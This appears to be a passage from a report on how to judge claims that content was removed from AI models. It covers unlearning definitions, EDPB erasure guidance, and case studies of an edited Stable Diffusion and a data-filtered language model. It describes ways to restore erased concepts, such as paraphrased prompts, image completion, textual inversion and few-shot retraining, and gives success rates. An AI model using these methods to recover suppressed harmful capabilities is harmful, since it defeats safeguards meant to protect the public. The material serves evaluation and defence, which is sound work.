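One view is that any recoverable trace of the target means the removal has failed. The best argument for this view is that nobody knows what attackers will try next year. A trace that only a probe can read today might be the starting point for an easy attack later, and a developer who has released the weights can't take them back.

A probe could read a CIFAR-10 class from a classifier that had never seen that class, which is a problem for this view. By this standard, a model can fail to forget something it never learned. It makes more sense to count only traces that are absent from a model never trained on the target data. Such a trace refutes the claim that the edited model matches one never trained on that data, and it is a good reason to look for an attack that uses the trace. But it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since activations can carry information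 that the rest of the network doesn't use.

Most formal definitions of unlearning require only that the edited model match one never trained on the target data, which is the most any unlearning method can achieve. An edit also fails this standard if it removes so much that the model can't read a passage in the prompt.

CommonCanvas is a hard case for this standard. It matches a never-trained model because it never trained on unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it still drew him, and a rights holder could object to the drawing. Similarly, a model might work out a toxic molecule from school chemistry. As models get better at reasoning, never-trained models will make more of these inferences, so a match that is harmless at one model size may not be at another. Matching is the right test of whether a removal worked, but the developer still has to argue that a never-trained model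 would be safe.

A third answer is that only what users can do with the model counts, because a model does harm through its use. This fits the template by Goemans and colleagues, in which how hard testers should try depends on the attacker's skill. Limited effort may be enough for an unskilled attacker, but testers should use the best available prompts, tools and further training for a sophisticated one.

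A model's users can change suddenly. Suppose a company runs an edited image generator on its own servers and somebody steals the weights. The model hasn't changed, but whoever has the weights can now retrain it, and a few pictures may be enough to restore what the edit suppressed. So "users" has to include anyone who might realistically get hold of the model while the claim is in force, and the developer has to defend its security as well as its edit.

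Shumailov and colleagues give the most sceptical answer, that developers need to filter inputs and outputs no matter what they have removed from the model. This is hard to dispute for a hosted service. But people who download the weights can run them without the filter, which leaves the removal as the only protection.

Filters also miss some harmful outputs, so it helps if the model produces fewer of them. If an edited model produces the target in response to a share $r$ of harmful requests, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those outputs, then the target gets through on a share $r \times m$ of harmful requests. However, the developer has to measure $m$ on the outputs that get past the edit. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are disguised, and the edit and the filter each fail on half of those, independently, and on none of the others. Each fails on 5% of harmful requests overall, and multiplying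 these rates gives 0.25%. But both fail on a quarter of the disguised requests, which is 2.5% of all harmful requests, or ten times as many.

### What European data-protection authorities require

Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, people can in some circumstances require a company to erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board notes in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model trained on such data isn't automatically anonymous.

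A model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it directly or to obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities should take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used", which includes the time and money an attacker would need. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use.

In one respect this standard is stricter than most unlearning tests, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person whose data went into training. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 people and the model reliably recites the home address of one. The average rate is only 0.01%, but the model still fails because of that one person.

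The EDPB lists attacks that developers could test for, including membership inference, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. It warns that passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. In privacy research, "model inversion" usually means recovering information about the training data from the model, which is different from searching for the seed that reproduces a picture the tester already has.

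Output filters can make personal data harder to obtain through queries, but they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting it. The EDPB lists techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the voluntary extra measures that can help a company justify its use of the data. It doesn't say that such an edit satisfies a request for erasure. If a developer has used personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model. When deciding what is proportionate, the authority may consider whether the developer could correct the violation in another way, such as by retraining.

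A developer can't establish that a model is anonymous just by declaring it so. If the authority can't confirm from the documentation that the anonymization measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report when a model repeats their data and under what circumstances. Developers could then reproduce the problem and use it to test an unlearning method.

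In July 2026, the EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which set out a framework for deciding whether data is anonymous. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. By the same reasoning, an edited model might be anonymous for a customer who can only type questions but not for somebody who has the weights.

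The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the 2024 opinion, authorities should follow the most recent guidance on anonymisation, so the final version will probably affect how they judge models. The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), treats limits on memorisation and regurgitation as ways to reduce the risks of scraping, and doesn't present them as a form of erasure either.

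### Which definition for which claim

For each kind of claim, the table lists a suggested definition, a suggested comparison and a suggested result that would refute the claim. The "limit" is a rate, cost or level of uplift that the developer publishes before testing, and it should be stricter for worse harms.

| Access and harm | What "removed" should mean | Compare with | Result that would refute the claim |
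|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, short text requests only: users get the target | Generation from scratch fails, even with varied wording and hints | Original model, and a never-trained model given the same hints | The target appears more often than the limit allows |
| Hosted, accepts images or documents: users make something new from what they supply | The model can't complete a partial example or give dangerous help with a document | Never-trained model with the same inputs, and people with the same inputs but no model | The model produces new instances of the target, or uplift exceeds the limit |
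| Downloadable weights: attackers retrain or alter the model | Generation from scratch still fails after the best retraining an attacker could afford | Never-trained model with the same retraining, and people without the model | The target comes back within the attacker's budget |
| Privacy: somebody learns about a person | Nobody can extract the person's data from answers or weights | Model trained without that person's records | The data comes out although the tester didn't supply it, or a test reveals that the records were in the training data |
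| Copyright: the model copies a work | Generation from scratch fails for the work and close copies of it | Model trained without the work | A short prompt produces a long passage or a near-identical picture |

Most chat models belong in the second row even if they accept only text, because users can paste in a document. The copyright row covers copying in a model's outputs. Testing outputs can't answer a complaint that the developer trained on the work at all. For that, the developer needs reliable training records.

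In the row for downloadable weights, the comparison with a model never trained on the target shows whether the edit worked, but the edited model's safety depends on the attacker's resources. If both models learn the target in an afternoon, the edit may have been perfect, but it delays an attacker by an afternoon at most.

No row in the table uses linear decodability as its definition, because a probe that can tell churches from other buildings doesn't by itself let anyone generate a picture of a church. Probes are still useful for showing where to search harder, especially when an attacker will have the weights. Reconstructing a complete picture is useful in the same way, but it isn't the definition either, because the attacker already has the picture.

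A claim about downloadable weights also has to account for future attacks. Goemans and colleagues note that developers can't effectively take an open model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight. They also warn that some attackers, especially states, may have better training data than the testers. It is therefore prudent to test with a larger budget than today's likely attacker has.

### An edited image generator, first hosted and then released

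Suppose a company uses ESD to erase some everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects are harmless, but they stand in for content the company has good reason to remove. The measurements come from several studies that used different objects, classifiers and versions of ESD, so they are only a rough guide.

The company first offers the generator as a hosted service that accepts only text. When testers asked for an erased object by name, the detection rate ranged from 0.5% to 26.5% across the studies. In EMMA, the rate was 38.3% for long descriptions that avoided the name, compared with 76.8% for the original model. If the company had promised a rate of at most 1% for any text request, the result for descriptions would be enough to refute that claim.

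The company could defend saying that its edited model draws these objects much less often when customers ask for them by name and that detailed descriptions often still work, but not that the model can no longer draw them.

The company could make a stronger claim about the service by adding a filter that checks each image before the customer sees it. If the filter catches 95% of the objects that the edited model draws, customers would still see one in about 1.9% of requests with long descriptions. The company would have to measure the filter's catch rate on the edited model's images, because an edit can change what the objects look like.

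If customers can also upload pictures, the company needs new tests. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, one version of ESD produced the target in 32.5% of images when it finished pictures that the original model had barely begun. This suggests that uploads might also bring back the target, though customers would upload finished pictures. Before claiming anything about uploads, the company should add noise to uploaded pictures and compare what the edited and never-trained models make of them.

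Once the company releases the weights, people can teach the generator a new word for the erased object, which brought the object back in 31.8% or 65.9% of images, depending on the version of ESD. They can also train it on a few pictures, which raised the detection rate from 0.5% to 47% in experiments by Liu and Zhang. Without a comparison model that was never trained on the object, these results don't show how much of it the edit left behind. But someone judging whether the release is safe mainly cares that the object can be brought back easily. High reconstruction rates, such as those from TINA+, add little to that judgment, because whoever supplied the picture already has it.

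For the release, the company could defend the statement "The model seldom draws these objects when asked by name, but people with the weights can often restore them with a few pictures and little computation," but not "We have removed these objects from the weights, so the model is safe to release."

In this case, the release might do little extra harm, because the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is openly available and anyone who wants the objects can use it. The edit mainly helps people who don't want to come across them by accident. If the company had kept the original private, the edited weights could give attackers an ability they didn't have before.

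### A language model trained on filtered data

The strongly filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained starts from a better position, because it never saw most of the relevant papers. But the usual comparison with a never-trained model can't assess it, because the filtered model is itself the stand-in for a never-trained model and its excess recovery is therefore zero by definition. The developer has to find out what the filter missed and whether a model like this is safe.

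Experts could check the filter by reading a random sample of the documents it kept. Suppose they read 1,000 and find nothing about the target. As with 1,000 images that show no churches, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 300,000 documents in a training set of 100 million. A larger sample would help, and so would a search for documents that discuss the subject without using blocklisted terms.

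If the developer hosts the model and users supply no documents, the main evidence is the biology test. The model scored at chance on it with the answer options hidden, but about ten points above chance with them shown. The developer could defend the claim that, without source material, the model does no better than chance on this test when the answer options are hidden, but not the claim that the model knows nothing that would help someone build a biological weapon.

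The safety claim changes if users can paste in papers or the model can search the web. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered model answered almost as well as the unfiltered one. This refutes any claim that the model can't use the filtered material. But it is weak evidence about uplift, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a layperson who had the abstract. A better test of uplift would use harmless stand-ins for tasks that people find difficult even with the papers, and compare people who have the model with people who don't.

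The developer could defensibly say that the model lacks much of this knowledge but can use relevant documents that somebody gives it, and that the developer hasn't measured how much this helps a non-expert. It could not defend the claim that the filter makes the model safe to connect to a search engine.

If a developer releases the weights, the retraining results are the best evidence. The developer could say that retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers did not bring the model up to the level of the unfiltered model, but not that nobody can teach the model this subject.

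The first of those sentences describes only the filter, which isn't enough for a safety claim. The unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on the version of the test with hidden options, so it may already be too weak to help an attacker much. An inability argument might then hold for both models, with the filter adding some margin. For a much larger model, the argument would depend more on the filter, and the developer would need to repeat the tests because such a model could work out more from the ordinary biology left in its training data.
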